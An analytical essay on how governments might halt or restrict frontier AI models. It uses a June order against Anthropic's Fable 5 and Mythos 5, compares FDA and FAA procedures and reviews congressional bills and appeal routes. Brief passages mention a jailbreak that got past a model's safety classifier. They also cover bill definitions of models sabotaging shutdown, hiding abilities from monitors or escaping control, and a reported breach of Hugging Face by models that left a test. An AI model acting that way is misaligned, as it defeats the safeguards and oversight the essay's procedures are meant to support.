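A defect in an AI model is harder to define than a mechanical one. Tom's Hardware points out that Fable 5 can still find the vulnerabilities described in the Amazon report, because the new classifier detects and diverts the request without removing the model's ability. Removing the ability would also have hurt defenders, whereas a mechanical defect such as a cracked bolt helps nobody. Drugs are a closer comparison, since a property that harms some patients may help others. The FDA can allow a trial to continue with a lower dose or different patients, and an AI regulator could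 restrict who may use an ability while leaving it in the model.

### What a halt can undo

A developer can withdraw a hosted model much faster than an airline can repair a fleet, but withdrawing the model doesn't recover stolen weights or saved attack code. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a study of how companies use models internally, left aviation out of its main comparisons because aviation may not have AI's wide reach or speed, or be as hard to repair. It instead compared AI with dangerous biological agents, new chemicals and pesticides.

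A useful aviation rule requires manufacturers to get a special certificate from the FAA before they flight-test a new aircraft. American AI companies need no equivalent permission to start using a new model internally, although someone could steal the weights at that stage too.

### Equal treatment of rivals

Whether it was fair to act against one company depends partly on the dispute over Fable 5's bypass. If Anthropic was right that other models could do the same things, restricting one model would do little for security and would send its customers to competitors. If officials were right that the bypass gave access to Mythos's full abilities, Fable 5 was a special case, and an order against one company was easier to justify. The Commerce Department's letter named Anthropic's two models, so officials didn't have to show which account was correct.

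A directive would have required officials to define the danger and identify every product likely to share it. An AI directive might cover all publicly available models that write working exploits for previously unknown software flaws when a user phrases the request in a certain way. Testers would run the same prompts on each developer's models. If GPT-5.5 failed, OpenAI would have to fix it by the same deadline as Anthropic. If only Fable 5 failed, only Anthropic would have to act, but its competitors could see why.

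An aviation regulator's directive on an aircraft normally covers one type design, so grounding the 737 MAX left competing Airbus jets in service. A directive on an engine or part is a better precedent for pausing models from several AI labs, because it can apply to aircraft from several manufacturers. An AI regulator would have to go further and define the class of models covered by what they can do, since OpenAI and Anthropic build theirs separately.

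Officials wouldn't have to restrict every model at once. The FAA grounded the MD-11 first and added the MD-10 and DC-10 six days later. The Commerce Department could likewise have acted against Fable 5 first and then tested its competitors, but it announced no such plan. The White House asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 two weeks later, which suggests its concern went beyond Anthropic. Anthropic may also have come first for an innocent reason, since sources told Fox Business that officials had warned the company its release would be the first test case for the June executive order.

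The government's history with Anthropic makes this explanation harder to trust. R Street Institute notes that President Trump had ordered federal agencies in February to stop using Anthropic's models, and that the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply chain risk. It describes the June order as a selective use of export controls against "a disfavored firm". *Trump Administration Veers from the Rule of Law* (Frazier, 2026) also objects to singling out one company's models.

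Supporters of strong regulation also made this complaint. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), supports a federal power to block models but wants the government to use it "consistently across industry, without favor". Anthropic's legislative proposal would hold all covered models of equivalent capability to the same standards. Anthropic has an interest in this principle after June, but under it Anthropic would also have to accept a restriction if a competitor's similar model proved dangerous.

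Equal treatment has a practical limit because a US directive would have little effect on Kimi K2.7 if its Chinese developer ignored it. Users who lost access to American models could then switch to one that nobody had fixed. This is a reason to ask whether a halt would reduce the danger at all, but it doesn't justify restricting one American developer but not another.

### Matching the procedure to the case

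The third premise is only partly true. Both sides can often examine the same evidence, and legislation could supply the mandate and the duty of equal treatment. But a measure of harm is still some way off, and it may never be possible to remove a dangerous ability without removing a useful one. The similarities are enough for officials to borrow parts of each procedure, provided they choose the right one.

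A clinical hold is the better comparison when a single developer has not yet released its product, as with GPT-5.6. The developer has most of the evidence, and a staged release limits who is exposed, much as a trial does. Under a partial hold, officials could still have restricted GPT-5.6 to about 20 customers, but they would have had to give OpenAI a written list of deficiencies to answer.

The FDA can hold a clinical trial for lack of information, but a similar power over AI models would need tighter limits. A drug company can usually run the missing toxicology study, whereas an AI developer can't prove that no user will ever draw a dangerous ability out of its model. Officials could therefore hold the model indefinitely unless they had to name the test they wanted.

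An airworthiness directive would suit cases where testers find a weakness in deployed models from several developers. Officials could describe the dangerous behaviour, list the affected models and set a deadline. Alternative methods of compliance would be especially useful, since one developer might retrain its model while another added a filter or checked its customers' identities. If a developer had published the model's weights, a directive could still bind cloud companies that offered the model, as aviation directives bind airlines, but it couldn't reach someone running a private copy.

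Fable 5 fell between the two cases. It was already public, and nobody had yet established whether other models shared its weakness. Officials could have started with a short-term order on Fable 5 alone, tested the other models, and then either issued a directive covering all the affected models or explained why Fable 5 was different.

### Adversaries and secret evidence

Attackers look for jailbreaks in AI models and adapt after each fix, whereas mechanical parts fail without anyone trying to make them fail. If every attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting past a filter, someone who tried 100 times would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, and a developer can close the accounts of people who keep trying. Even so, a low failure rate per request is much less reassuring when the person making the requests is trying to cause a failure.

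Adversaries also make publication riskier. The FAA can describe a faulty part without making it more likely to break, but a detailed notice about a jailbreak would help people use it. Software security handles this problem through coordinated disclosure, in which a researcher reports a flaw privately to the company responsible, gives it time to prepare a fix and then publishes. Google's Project Zero, a team that hunts for software flaws, normally allows 90 days. Officials issuing an AI directive could do the same, giving every affected developer the technical details first and publishing them after the fixes.

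Coordinated disclosure relies on cooperation and gives nobody the power to stop a product. A patch can often remove a particular software flaw, but Anthropic expects people to keep finding new jailbreaks whatever it does.

Developers also need a reason to report problems. *Beyond Training* (2026) discusses a proposal by the legal scholar Chatzipanagiotis to improve the EU AI Act's incident reporting by borrowing from aviation, which separates reporting from liability and has independent authorities investigate. In the United States too, a developer will be less willing to report a jailbreak if the report can lead to a 90-minute ultimatum.

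Neither comparison applies well to national security secrecy. The FDA and the FAA withhold information mainly to protect companies' trade secrets, which the companies already know. When the evidence is classified intelligence, the government may withhold it from the developer that has to answer it, which leaves the developer unable to correct any mistakes in it.

Export licensing is better suited to cases that involve secret information, because officials can act on intelligence and notify a company privately. But the June order had few of the protections that make medical holds and aviation directives tolerable. Rozenshtein called it a "standardless export letter" based on contested technical facts. Export law also restricts who may use a model without limiting what the model can do.

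Nuclear regulation deals with both theft and secrecy. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) finds that nuclear models appear dominant in AI governance, particularly in proposals about catastrophic risk. Amodei thinks the most powerful systems may eventually resemble weaponisable nuclear material more than aircraft, and would then need stricter rules. But nuclear material, unlike a file of model weights, is scarce and hard to produce, and inspectors can count it.

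## Grounds, time limits and conditions for resuming release

A sound procedure for halting an AI model has seven parts: an authorised requester, written grounds, a standard of evidence, the narrowest adequate restriction, a time limit, a default outcome when that limit expires, and stated conditions for release. The June order against Anthropic came from an official with a claim to legal authority and included a vague written reason, but it lacked most of the other parts. Some parts need a new law or a published government policy, but a developer can prepare its own side of the procedure without waiting for either.

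### Who may ask, and on what evidence

An authorised requester is an official named in law or published policy as able to request a halt. If only one office has this authority, a developer can check that a request is genuine and can tell the government's position from one agency's concern. OpenAI heard from two White House offices and the commerce secretary about GPT-5.6, while the NSA was responsible for the classified benchmarks. But the authorised office may not be the one that found the danger, and referring the matter to it can take hours. Relying on a single office also gives one political appointee a lot of power over an industry. Deputies who can act at night would address the delay, but only the other parts of the procedure limit the appointee's power.

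The requester should put the grounds in writing, including the dangerous behaviour, the model version and how officials learned of the problem. In June, Anthropic couldn't tell which of the officials' worries it had to address. If writing the reason down would expose an intelligence source or teach people the attack, officials could still give a one-page statement to a few employees with security clearances, since the developer can't fix the problem if nobody there may know the reason. In an emergency, officials could telephone first and write within 24 hours.

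The longer a restriction lasts, the stronger the evidence officials should need to justify it. One credible report might justify a few days. A restriction of several weeks should rest on a repeatable test that compares the model with those people can already use. People who worry about catastrophic risks object that proof may come only when the disaster happens, and that for biological weapons nobody can run the decisive experiment. This is a good argument for a low threshold on the first day, but a weaker one for keeping it low a month later, when the government and the lab have both had time to test the model.

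### How much to restrict, and until when

Officials should choose the narrowest restriction that deals with the danger, because a broader one cuts off more users, including security teams that use these models to repair software. The June order covered two models, although the reported bypass affected the safeguards of only one.

In the first hours, however, officials may not know which narrow restriction will work, and one that people can get around gives false assurance. A narrowly written restriction can also turn out to be total in practice, as the June order did. Officials therefore need to ask the developer which restrictions it can carry out before they decide.

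A time limit on a pause makes officials reconsider it and gives customers a date to plan around. Officials can renew the pause if they still have good grounds when the limit runs out. This matters because, as critics can fairly point out, a dangerous ability doesn't disappear on a set date, and an attacker can wait for that date. If the limit is very short, officials who haven't finished testing may write a weak justification to keep the model offline.

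Officials should state what the developer must do or show before release. For example, they might require a new filter to block 99% of attempts in a test that both sides can run. A developer could then tune its filter to that test and fix little else, so testers should withhold some of the prompts. When nobody knows the cause of a problem yet, as when the FAA grounded the 737 MAX, officials can't state sensible conditions on the first day, but they can at least set a date by which they will.

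### What happens when the time runs out

In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, AI governance consultant De Mooy (2026) set out a test for the White House's review framework two days after the White House announced that it was complete. De Mooy accepts that reviewing powerful models before release is reasonable. But the executive order allows "up to thirty days" without defining when that period starts, what justifies an extension or what happens when it ends.

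De Mooy proposes a maximum period, after which the developer may release the model. Officials who wanted to restrict it for longer would have to invoke a specific legal power and state their basis. Every review would end in one of five ways:

- the release proceeds
- the release proceeds with conditions
- the developer deploys the model to a limited group
- officials delay it for a fixed period while they gather more evidence
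- officials restrict it under an identified legal authority.

Officials would explain each outcome in writing, citing published standards. De Mooy thinks they could publish the standards without revealing classified tests, since public export rules have long specified the encryption key length that triggers a control while the government's methods stayed secret. A closed list of outcomes would also have made officials say which one applied to GPT-5.6, whose customers they approved one at a time while later denying that any approval was necessary.

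The main worry about a default to release is that it rewards developers for stalling. A developer could give testers access late, answer their questions slowly and launch on the 31st day. But a default to continued restriction, like the FDA's for clinical holds, rewards officials for stalling.

It is easier to stop a developer from stalling than to make officials hurry. The clock could start only when testers have working access to the model, and pause whenever they are waiting for an answer from the developer. A developer can't put similar pressure on an agency, especially one it is afraid to annoy. De Mooy's default is therefore better when officials have asked for time but haven't found anything.

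It needs two exceptions. The first is when a developer plans to publish a model's weights, because a mistaken release can't be undone. The second is when testers have already reproduced a serious danger, because it would be reckless to release the model just because someone missed a deadline. In either case, a more senior official could sign a single short extension. The fourth outcome on De Mooy's list needs a similar limit, or officials could keep ordering one fixed delay after another.

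### What a lab can promise alone

Only the government can supply legal authority, share classified evidence, bind itself to a deadline and apply the same rule to competitors. But a lab can decide in advance how it will handle a request, and could publish commitments like these.

| Commitment | What it might say | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Named contact | A duty officer and two deputies answer officials at any hour | Officials may still ring the chief executive |
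| Decision-maker | The chief executive decides, or a named deputy if nobody can reach them within an hour | A deputy may be too cautious to refuse |
| Reply deadline | The company acknowledges a request within an hour and answers within 24 | Officials may demand an answer sooner |
| Tested ways to restrict access | Twice a year, staff practise cutting off one country, one set of organisations or one group of employees | The company must know more about its users |
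| Continuity for critical customers | Hospitals, banks and security teams move to an older model | The older model may have the same flaw |
| Equal treatment of formal and informal requests | Every request gets the same log entry, decision-maker and demand for written grounds | Officials who wanted a quiet word may resent it |

The fourth commitment would have made the most difference in June, when Anthropic couldn't separate its users by nationality. But checking the citizenship of hundreds of millions of people for a rare emergency is a serious intrusion, and it wouldn't help against an American attacker. Sorting customers by verified organisation needs less personal data and would work for more kinds of halt.

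Customers need continuity because they have built these models into their work. De Mooy points out that universities, health systems and banks discovered in June that the government could switch off a critical supplier without warning. Anthropic already sends some blocked requests to an older model, so it has part of what it needs to provide a fallback. But a list of protected customers would cause problems, because attackers would target the organisations on it and those left off would suspect favouritism.

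The company follows the same steps for formal and informal requests so that officials can't avoid giving reasons by telephoning instead of sending a letter. It must still comply with a valid order, but it may refuse a request.

### Three proposals in Congress

None of the three main congressional proposals is law. Two are bipartisan bills introduced in the House on 23 July 2026, and the third is a discussion draft.

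| | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act | Great American AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger for a halt | An "imminent catastrophic risk" | A "covered incident" that has already occurred | No halt power |
| Who decides | The commerce secretary | The homeland security secretary | Not applicable |
| Time limit | 45 days for a provisional order; 90 days for a final order, renewable | None | Not applicable |
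| Review | A hearing, with a decision within 30 days of the request; court review of final orders | Reconsideration within five days; court review | Not applicable |
| Disclosure | Publication of final orders; notice to Congress within three days | Notice to users where practicable; a report to Congress | Published safety frameworks and model reports; incident reports to the government |
| Status | H.R. 9925, in committee | H.R. 9917, in committee | Discussion draft |

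The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) comes closest to a full procedure. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The incident must involve a model helping with certain weapons (including cyber weapons), committing a serious harmful act without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

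The commerce secretary could issue a provisional order based on a preliminary judgment. The developer would first get notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger was too imminent. A final order would require a written finding with its factual basis. Both orders would have to describe the source of the risk "with reasonable particularity", give the criteria for lifting the restriction, and describe any corrective action that would remove the danger. A developer could apply to have the order lifted and would get an answer within 14 days.

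Under the bill, as under De Mooy's default, orders would lapse unless the secretary acted. But a provisional order and one final order could together last 135 days, and the secretary could renew the final order any number of times by making a new finding each time. The secretary could limit an order to particular users or uses. The bill does not require the secretary to start with the narrowest option, but the secretary would have to lift any part of an order that was no longer needed.

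The definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that people can already get in similar form from a source "other than a foundation model". Anthropic's comparison in June with other companies' models therefore wouldn't have qualified for this exclusion. Anthropic could have argued instead that help from those models was already "publicly available", a phrase that appears elsewhere in the definition.

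The other clause makes the bill's procedure the only way for federal officials to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. It covers any action with that "purpose or effect", which might include an informal request backed by a threat. A developer could sue over such a request. Officials might avoid the clause by citing a different reason, such as diversion to a foreign military. The Center for American Progress wants disclosure and court review to apply whatever authority officials use, which would cover those cases too.

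The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) is designed for systems that have already gone wrong. Covered incidents include a model sabotaging a lawful shutdown, hiding an ability from monitors or escaping control. They also include unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in damage. Someone getting past a filter isn't listed, so the Fable 5 bypass probably wouldn't have qualified.

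TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) reported that lawmakers cited the breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's models in support of the bill. But that breach began in a test, and the bill's definition excludes anything that happens in structured testing. Lawyers could argue either way about whether that exclusion covers a model that leaves its test environment.

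The Kill Switch Act would require an order to fit the nature and immediacy of the incident, but it sets no end date for an order and no conditions for lifting it. Regulators writing the rules on shutdown capability would have to consider smaller steps, such as slowing a model, disabling one ability, or moving customers to a backup or an earlier version. A developer would have 48 hours to ask for reconsideration, and the request would count as refused if officials didn't answer within five days. The penalty for disobeying an order could reach $20 million a day, twice the maximum daily civil penalty for violating an order under the FRONTIER Act.

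The draft text of the *Great American AI Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), dated 2 June, covers safety frameworks, incident reports and outside audits. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary, Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* summarizes the whole draft and lists no emergency power to suspend a model. The draft would also stop governments from using information that a company has given CAISI about an activity to regulate that activity. Companies would probably share more under that rule, but officials might find a danger in a voluntary test and be unable to act on the result.

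According to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, the FRONTIER Act is the legislative text for one part of that draft. Its sponsors introduced the bill, which includes the emergency power, six weeks after the order against Anthropic.

LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) listed that bill as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September, and PolicyRisk's *AI Kill Switch Act* listed the other as in committee in late August. Unless Congress passes them first, both bills will lapse when its current term ends on 3 January 2027, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them. ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) found little urgency in Congress or the White House in September. The next Congress may move faster. Johnson's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reported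 that Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader in the House, has called AI regulation a top priority for the new Democratic majority.

### Amodei's outline and the charge of regulatory capture

Dario Amodei wants Congress to go beyond emergency orders. His essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which also announced Anthropic's training delay, proposes legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators who work inside the labs, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing the frontier as a whole.

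The speed limit would make a developer wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build the next one. Unlike a halt request, it would apply to every covered developer without an official having to ask. This would leave less room for favouritism, but it would also delay a safe model as long as a dangerous one. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait on itself. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, relays a Reuters observation that this is far shorter than the wait Amodei proposes for the law.

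Amodei said the government could pace AI development by limiting the computing power that companies use for AI research, or by blocking training and deployment until a developer has the right safeguards. Johnson reports that Amodei prefers the second method because it gives companies a reason to build safer technology, and that he suggested the Commerce Department's testing centre could decide when a pause is warranted. Amodei still opposes a general halt to AI development.

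*Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture". Regulatory capture happens when an industry shapes its regulation to serve itself, for example by supporting rules that newcomers can't afford to follow. Amodei had acknowledged in September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), that Anthropic's support for regulation attracts this accusation.

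Sacks's argument has some substance. Anthropic can afford auditors and embedded evaluators, and it is already helping to write the scale that officials might use to judge jailbreaks. On the day Amodei published, the leaders of OpenAI and Google DeepMind also called for limits, but this doesn't refute Sacks, since leading companies may share an interest in keeping others out.

A power to halt dangerous models is poorly suited to protecting a market leader, however, because the strongest models are the most likely to trigger it. The greater risk of capture is that a leading company might influence the tests, or report a competitor's weakness at a time that suits its own interests. Published criteria and equal treatment would reduce both risks. Congress can also exempt small companies from some requirements. Under the FRONTIER Act, only developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least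 $10 billion in AI spending over three years would need continuing independent assessment.

Constantin (2026) reported in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that Sacks prefers to leave safety to the developers and rely on product liability to discipline them. Liability gives a company a reason to be careful without having an official choose release dates. But courts award damages after the harm, and no company could pay for a large enough catastrophe. Liability can work alongside a power to halt releases, but it can't stop a release that is about to cause harm.

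Other critics think Amodei asks for too little. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so he wants an early pause in AI research followed by an attempt at an international agreement. If he is right, a procedure for delaying single models by days or weeks deals with only a small part of the problem.

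### When a delay is worth its cost

A delay is worthwhile as long as the expected harm it prevents outweighs its downsides. The expected harm prevented is the probability of the harm, multiplied by its size and by the share of it that the delay would prevent.

Suppose testers find a bypass in a new model and, to use invented numbers, there is a 2% chance that attackers will use it to cause $10 billion in damage. The expected harm is $200 million. A 14-day delay would let the developer build a filter that prevents 80% of that expected harm, or $160 million. The delay would cost the developer and its customers $5 million a day, or $70 million in total, so it is worth having because it prevents more expected harm than it costs.

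The answer changes if attackers can get the same ability elsewhere. Suppose a halt then prevents only 10% of the expected harm.

| Situation | Expected harm prevented | Cost of 14 days | Worthwhile? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No competitor has a similar model | $160 million | $70 million | Yes |
| A competitor's similar model stays available | $20 million | $70 million | No |
| Officials halt both models, and both developers fix them | $160 million | $140 million | Yes, narrowly |
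| Officials halt both, but a similar model with published weights is available | $20 million | $140 million | No |

The cost might fall in the second situation because customers could switch to the competitor, but it would have to drop below $20 million to change the answer. The third situation shows why equal treatment can matter for security as well as fairness, since halting both models is barely worth the cost and halting only one is not.

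The developer and officials should repeat the calculation as they learn more. If the new filter cuts the chance of an attack to 0.2%, the remaining expected harm is $20 million, so delaying another two weeks, at a cost of $70 million, would not be worthwhile. If nobody builds a filter or repairs vulnerable software during the delay, it only postpones attacks by two weeks.

The rule is simple, but its inputs are hard to estimate. In the first situation, the delay breaks even at a probability of about 0.9%, and nobody can reliably tell a 0.5% chance from a 2% chance. The problem is worse for very large harms. A one-in-10,000 chance of $10 trillion in damage has an expected cost of $1 billion, so an official who can pick any small probability can justify almost any delay. The procedure therefore needs a standard of evidence as well as a calculation. The calculation still helps show where people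 disagree. In June, Anthropic and the government mostly disagreed about how much the bypass added to what attackers could already do, which in the calculation is the share of harm that a halt would prevent.

### The June order, day by day

The table applies the seven-part procedure to the order against Anthropic. It uses illustrative limits of 24 hours for written grounds, seven days for a first restriction, and 14 more days if officials make a written finding.

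| Date | What happened | What the procedure would require |
|---|---|---|
| Friday 12 June, day 0 | Officials telephone, reportedly set a 90-minute deadline and then issue an order covering both models | The authorised official calls Anthropic's duty officer and asks for the narrowest restriction on Fable 5 that is likely to hold, possibly a full suspension |
| Saturday 13 June, day 1 | Both models are offline, and Anthropic has only verbal evidence of the bypass | Anthropic receives written grounds and the Amazon report |
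| Monday 15 June, day 3 | Both models stay offline | Anthropic replies with its comparison of other models, and government testers repeat it |
| Friday 19 June, day 7 | Both models stay offline | Officials either make a written finding with conditions for release or let the restriction end |
| Friday 26 June, day 14 | Mythos 5 returns for a list of approved organisations | Testers check any new filter against the stated conditions |
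| Tuesday 30 June, day 18 | The Commerce Department withdraws the controls | The restriction has ended if the filter passed |
| Friday 3 July, day 21 | Fable 5 has been back for two days | The second limit runs out, and Fable 5 returns unless officials can justify a new restriction |

Fable 5 might have been offline for almost as long under this procedure. The bypass had got past its existing filter, so officials could reasonably have wanted the whole model withdrawn at first, and building and testing a better filter takes time. The procedure would have helped the partners using Mythos 5 for defensive work more, because nothing in the Amazon report required them to lose access for two weeks. If officials were also worried about one foreign partner, they could have named that partner. Anthropic would have known what it had to fix by the second day, and the criteria for an acceptable fix by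 the end of the first week.

Deadlines borrowed from drug regulation would have been too long to help in the Fable 5 case. The FDA has 30 days to explain a clinical hold in writing and 30 days to answer a company's complete response to the hold. Fable 5 was offline for 19 days, so the episode could have ended before Anthropic was due a written reason. A developer can change a filter in days, while a drug company may need months for an animal study.

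The FRONTIER Act has a similar problem. A provisional order issued on 12 June could have lasted until 27 July, and a hearing requested the same day could have gone undecided until 12 July. Only an application to lift the order, with its 14-day limit for an answer, would have been answered in time, on 26 June. Under the Kill Switch Act, an answer would have come by 19 June at the latest if the bypass had qualified as an incident, though silence could have counted as the answer.

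Shorter limits are realistic only if the government has enough people to do the testing. A centre as small as the one the Associated Press described in November would struggle to repeat a developer's tests over a weekend. The Great American AI Act would authorise $100 million a year for the centre from 2027 to 2029, which may speed up decisions as much as any deadline in the other two bills.

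## Routes of appeal

Even a well-run procedure will sometimes stop a model by mistake, and the developer then needs someone with the power to correct the mistake. "Appeal" can refer to any of four ways of doing this. Each corrects a different kind of mistake, and most take longer than the 19 days Fable 5 was offline.

| Kind of appeal | What it can correct | What it can't easily correct | Speed |
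|---|---|---|---|
| Reconsideration by the same official | A factual mistake, or a restriction that new evidence has made unnecessary | The official's own bias | Hours to months |
| Review by a higher or separate body | Poor judgment, or unequal treatment of two companies | A view that the whole government shares | Usually weeks or months |
| Technical re-examination by independent experts | A faulty test, or a wrong conclusion from a sound one | An order that officials had no power to issue | Days, if the experts are ready |
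| Judicial review | An unlawful order or an unfair procedure | A lawful order based on a debatable technical judgment | Weeks for a temporary ruling, months or years for a final one |

Asking the agency to reconsider is the cheapest route and often the fastest. Anthropic's talks with the Commerce Department in June amounted to such a request, and they ended with the department withdrawing its order. But an official who has publicly called a company dangerous has a reason not to back down. The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk in March and upheld the decision about three months later, as Miller (2026) reported in *US DoD reaffirmed Anthropic's supply chain risk designation, appeals court told*. Anthropic complained that the government should have told it sooner.

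The right route depends on what the lab and the government disagree about. Experts could have tested how much the bypass of Fable 5's safeguards helped attackers, but only a court or Congress can settle whether remote access to a model is an export.

### Why a request is hard to challenge

The Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on how federal agencies make decisions, lets courts review "final agency action". Under Bennett v. Spear (1997), an action is final if it completes the agency's decision-making and has legal consequences. The White House's request that OpenAI limit the release of GPT-5.6 had no legal consequences for OpenAI. If OpenAI had sued, the government could have cited its own statement that no permission was required.

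Judges look beyond the form of an action when deciding whether it is final. In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced in a post that military contractors could no longer do any business with Anthropic. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California held in *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) that this was final agency action, even though the government conceded that no statute authorised it. The post demanded immediate compliance, and the Pentagon could enforce it by quietly giving future contracts to other companies. A polite request that leaves the developer free to refuse is much harder to describe as final, so officials can make a request harder to challenge by wording it more gently, even if the developer fears the consequences of refusing. A First Amendment coercion claim avoids the finality problem but is difficult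 for other reasons.

A developer that doubts a request can ask for a formal order. It might reply the same day, describe what it thinks officials want, and ask whether they are ordering it, under which law, and who decided. It could add that it will release the model on a stated date unless it receives an order. If officials issue one, the developer has a document to challenge, and if they reply that they were only asking, it has written evidence that it may refuse.

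The risk is that officials respond with an order much broader than the request. OpenAI kept about 20 customers during its preview, while the order to Anthropic took two models away from everyone. A developer might reasonably prefer the informal restriction. It could agree to a delay of, say, ten days, record that the delay is voluntary, and require a new written request for any extension.

Before a launch, a developer could also ask the Bureau of Industry and Security for a written opinion on whether remote access to the model needs a licence. The opinion would put the government's position on record without time pressure. But companies may hesitate to ask because the bureau could say they need a licence.

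### Review of export-control decisions

A formal export order is easier to identify as a final decision, but Congress has made it hard to challenge. A company can first appeal under Part 756 of the Export Administration Regulations, which allows anyone "directly and adversely affected" by an action of the Bureau of Industry and Security to appeal in writing to the Under Secretary of Commerce for Industry and Security within 45 days. The Under Secretary may allow an informal hearing, but must decide within "a reasonable time" and give written reasons. The restriction stays in force during the appeal unless the Under Secretary agrees to suspend it.

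This procedure suits a company whose licence application a junior official has refused, but it was a poor fit for Anthropic because Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had signed the order himself and the Under Secretary works for him. The government could also have argued that the Secretary's letter wasn't an action of the bureau. Even if the appeal had gone ahead, a decision within "a reasonable time" could easily have taken longer than the 18 days the controls lasted.

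The main obstacle to challenging an export order in court is section 4821 of the Export Control Reform Act. It exempts the functions that officials exercise under the Act from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, including the provisions on judicial review, so a company can't use the usual argument that an agency acted arbitrarily, ignored important evidence or failed to explain itself. A request to delay a model isn't subject to this kind of review either, because it isn't final.

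Two kinds of claim remain. One is that officials exceeded their statutory authority (an ultra vires claim). In Changji Esquel Textile v. Raimondo (2022), a Chinese yarn maker argued that the Commerce Department couldn't put it on a trade blacklist over human rights. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, thought the claim unlikely to succeed. It required the company to show that the department had plainly exceeded its powers and broken a clear and specific prohibition. In a 2025 case about nuclear waste, the Supreme Court compared such claims to "a Hail Mary pass", a desperate throw in American football that rarely works.

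This standard weakens what looked like Anthropic's best argument, that remote access isn't an export, as the bureau's own opinions imply. An agency can misread a statute without violating a clear prohibition in it. Anthropic could have replied that the Act limits the department to exports and similar transfers, and a judge would then have had to decide whether that limit was a clear enough prohibition.

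The other kind of claim is constitutional, and it is more promising when officials have withheld their evidence. In Ralls v. Committee on Foreign Investment (2014), a Chinese-owned company challenged a presidential order to give up wind farm projects near a US Navy site in Oregon. Although the statute barred courts from reviewing the president's action, the D.C. Circuit held that Fifth Amendment due process entitled the company to see the unclassified evidence and answer it. In August 2026 the same court applied similar reasoning to Hesai, which the Pentagon had listed as a Chinese military company.

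To challenge a halt on due process grounds, a developer would need to show that it had lost something the Constitution protects, such as property or contracts. The government would probably answer that the danger was too urgent for a hearing. Urgency may justify acting without notice, but it would not justify keeping the company waiting a week for the evidence. A developer that won might get only the evidence and a chance to reply, and officials could then impose the same restriction again.

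### Legion LegalTech v. United States

Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes software for lawyers, is the Anthropic customer that sued over the June order. It filed case No. 1:26-cv-02225 in the federal district court in Washington on 23 June, asking the court to vacate the order. Stanciuc (2026), in *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown*, reports that Legion relied on Anthropic's models for its platform and that its developers included Canadians working from Canada.

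Legion argued that the government had exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the basis for most US sanctions, and had violated the Administrative Procedure Act. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) adds that the company claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5 and sought a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that would protect it while the case continued. Section 4821's exemption threatened the Administrative Procedure Act claim. Legion could have answered that the exemption covers only officials' actions under the export statute, and that a restriction on remote access falls outside it. Rozenshtein makes a similar argument about a supply chain law that bars review of actions taken "under such authority".

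The Commerce Department withdrew the order on 30 June, a week after Legion sued and before the judge had ruled. Nobody appears to have reported a ruling on Legion's claims since.

A customer has to establish standing, which means showing that the order caused it a real injury and that a ruling in its favour would help. This is harder for a customer than for the developer, because the order is addressed to the developer. Legion had a good case for standing because the order forbade Anthropic to serve Legion's Canadian developers, who then lost the tool they were using. An American hospital with only American staff would have had a weaker one. The order allowed Anthropic to serve the hospital, which lost access only because Anthropic couldn't separate American users from foreign ones. The hospital could still have argued that the government should have foreseen this, and courts have accepted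 such arguments when a third party's response was predictable.

Customers may be the only ones willing to sue. A developer needs officials' goodwill for its next release, while a customer such as a small software company may never deal with them again. But a customer usually knows less about the model than the developer does and hasn't seen the government's evidence.

When officials withdraw an order, they can argue that the case is moot, meaning that the court has nothing left to decide. Legion had asked the court to cancel the order and stop the government from enforcing it, but officials had withdrawn it by July. Legion also couldn't easily turn the case into a claim for lost profits, because the Administrative Procedure Act doesn't let people sue the government for damages. The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026) reported Legion's claim that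 a company can never regain the ground it loses during a suspension, because AI develops so quickly. If that is right, an 18-day suspension can cause permanent harm without compensation.

Courts recognise two exceptions to mootness that might help. Under the voluntary cessation rule, the government can't end a case by stopping the challenged conduct unless it shows that the conduct isn't reasonably likely to happen again. In FBI v. Fikre (2024), the government removed a man from the No Fly List and promised not to relist him based on the information it then had. The Supreme Court held unanimously that this wasn't enough to end his lawsuit. The Commerce Department didn't make even that limited a promise when it lifted the controls on Anthropic.

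The other exception covers disputes that are likely to recur and always end too soon for a court to decide. A suspension lasting only days easily meets the second condition. The first is harder to meet because the same plaintiff must reasonably expect to face the same treatment again, and the next order might concern a different developer's model or leave Americans' access alone. To keep such a case going, a customer could show that it still depends on the newest models and ask the judge to declare that remote access isn't an export.

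### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

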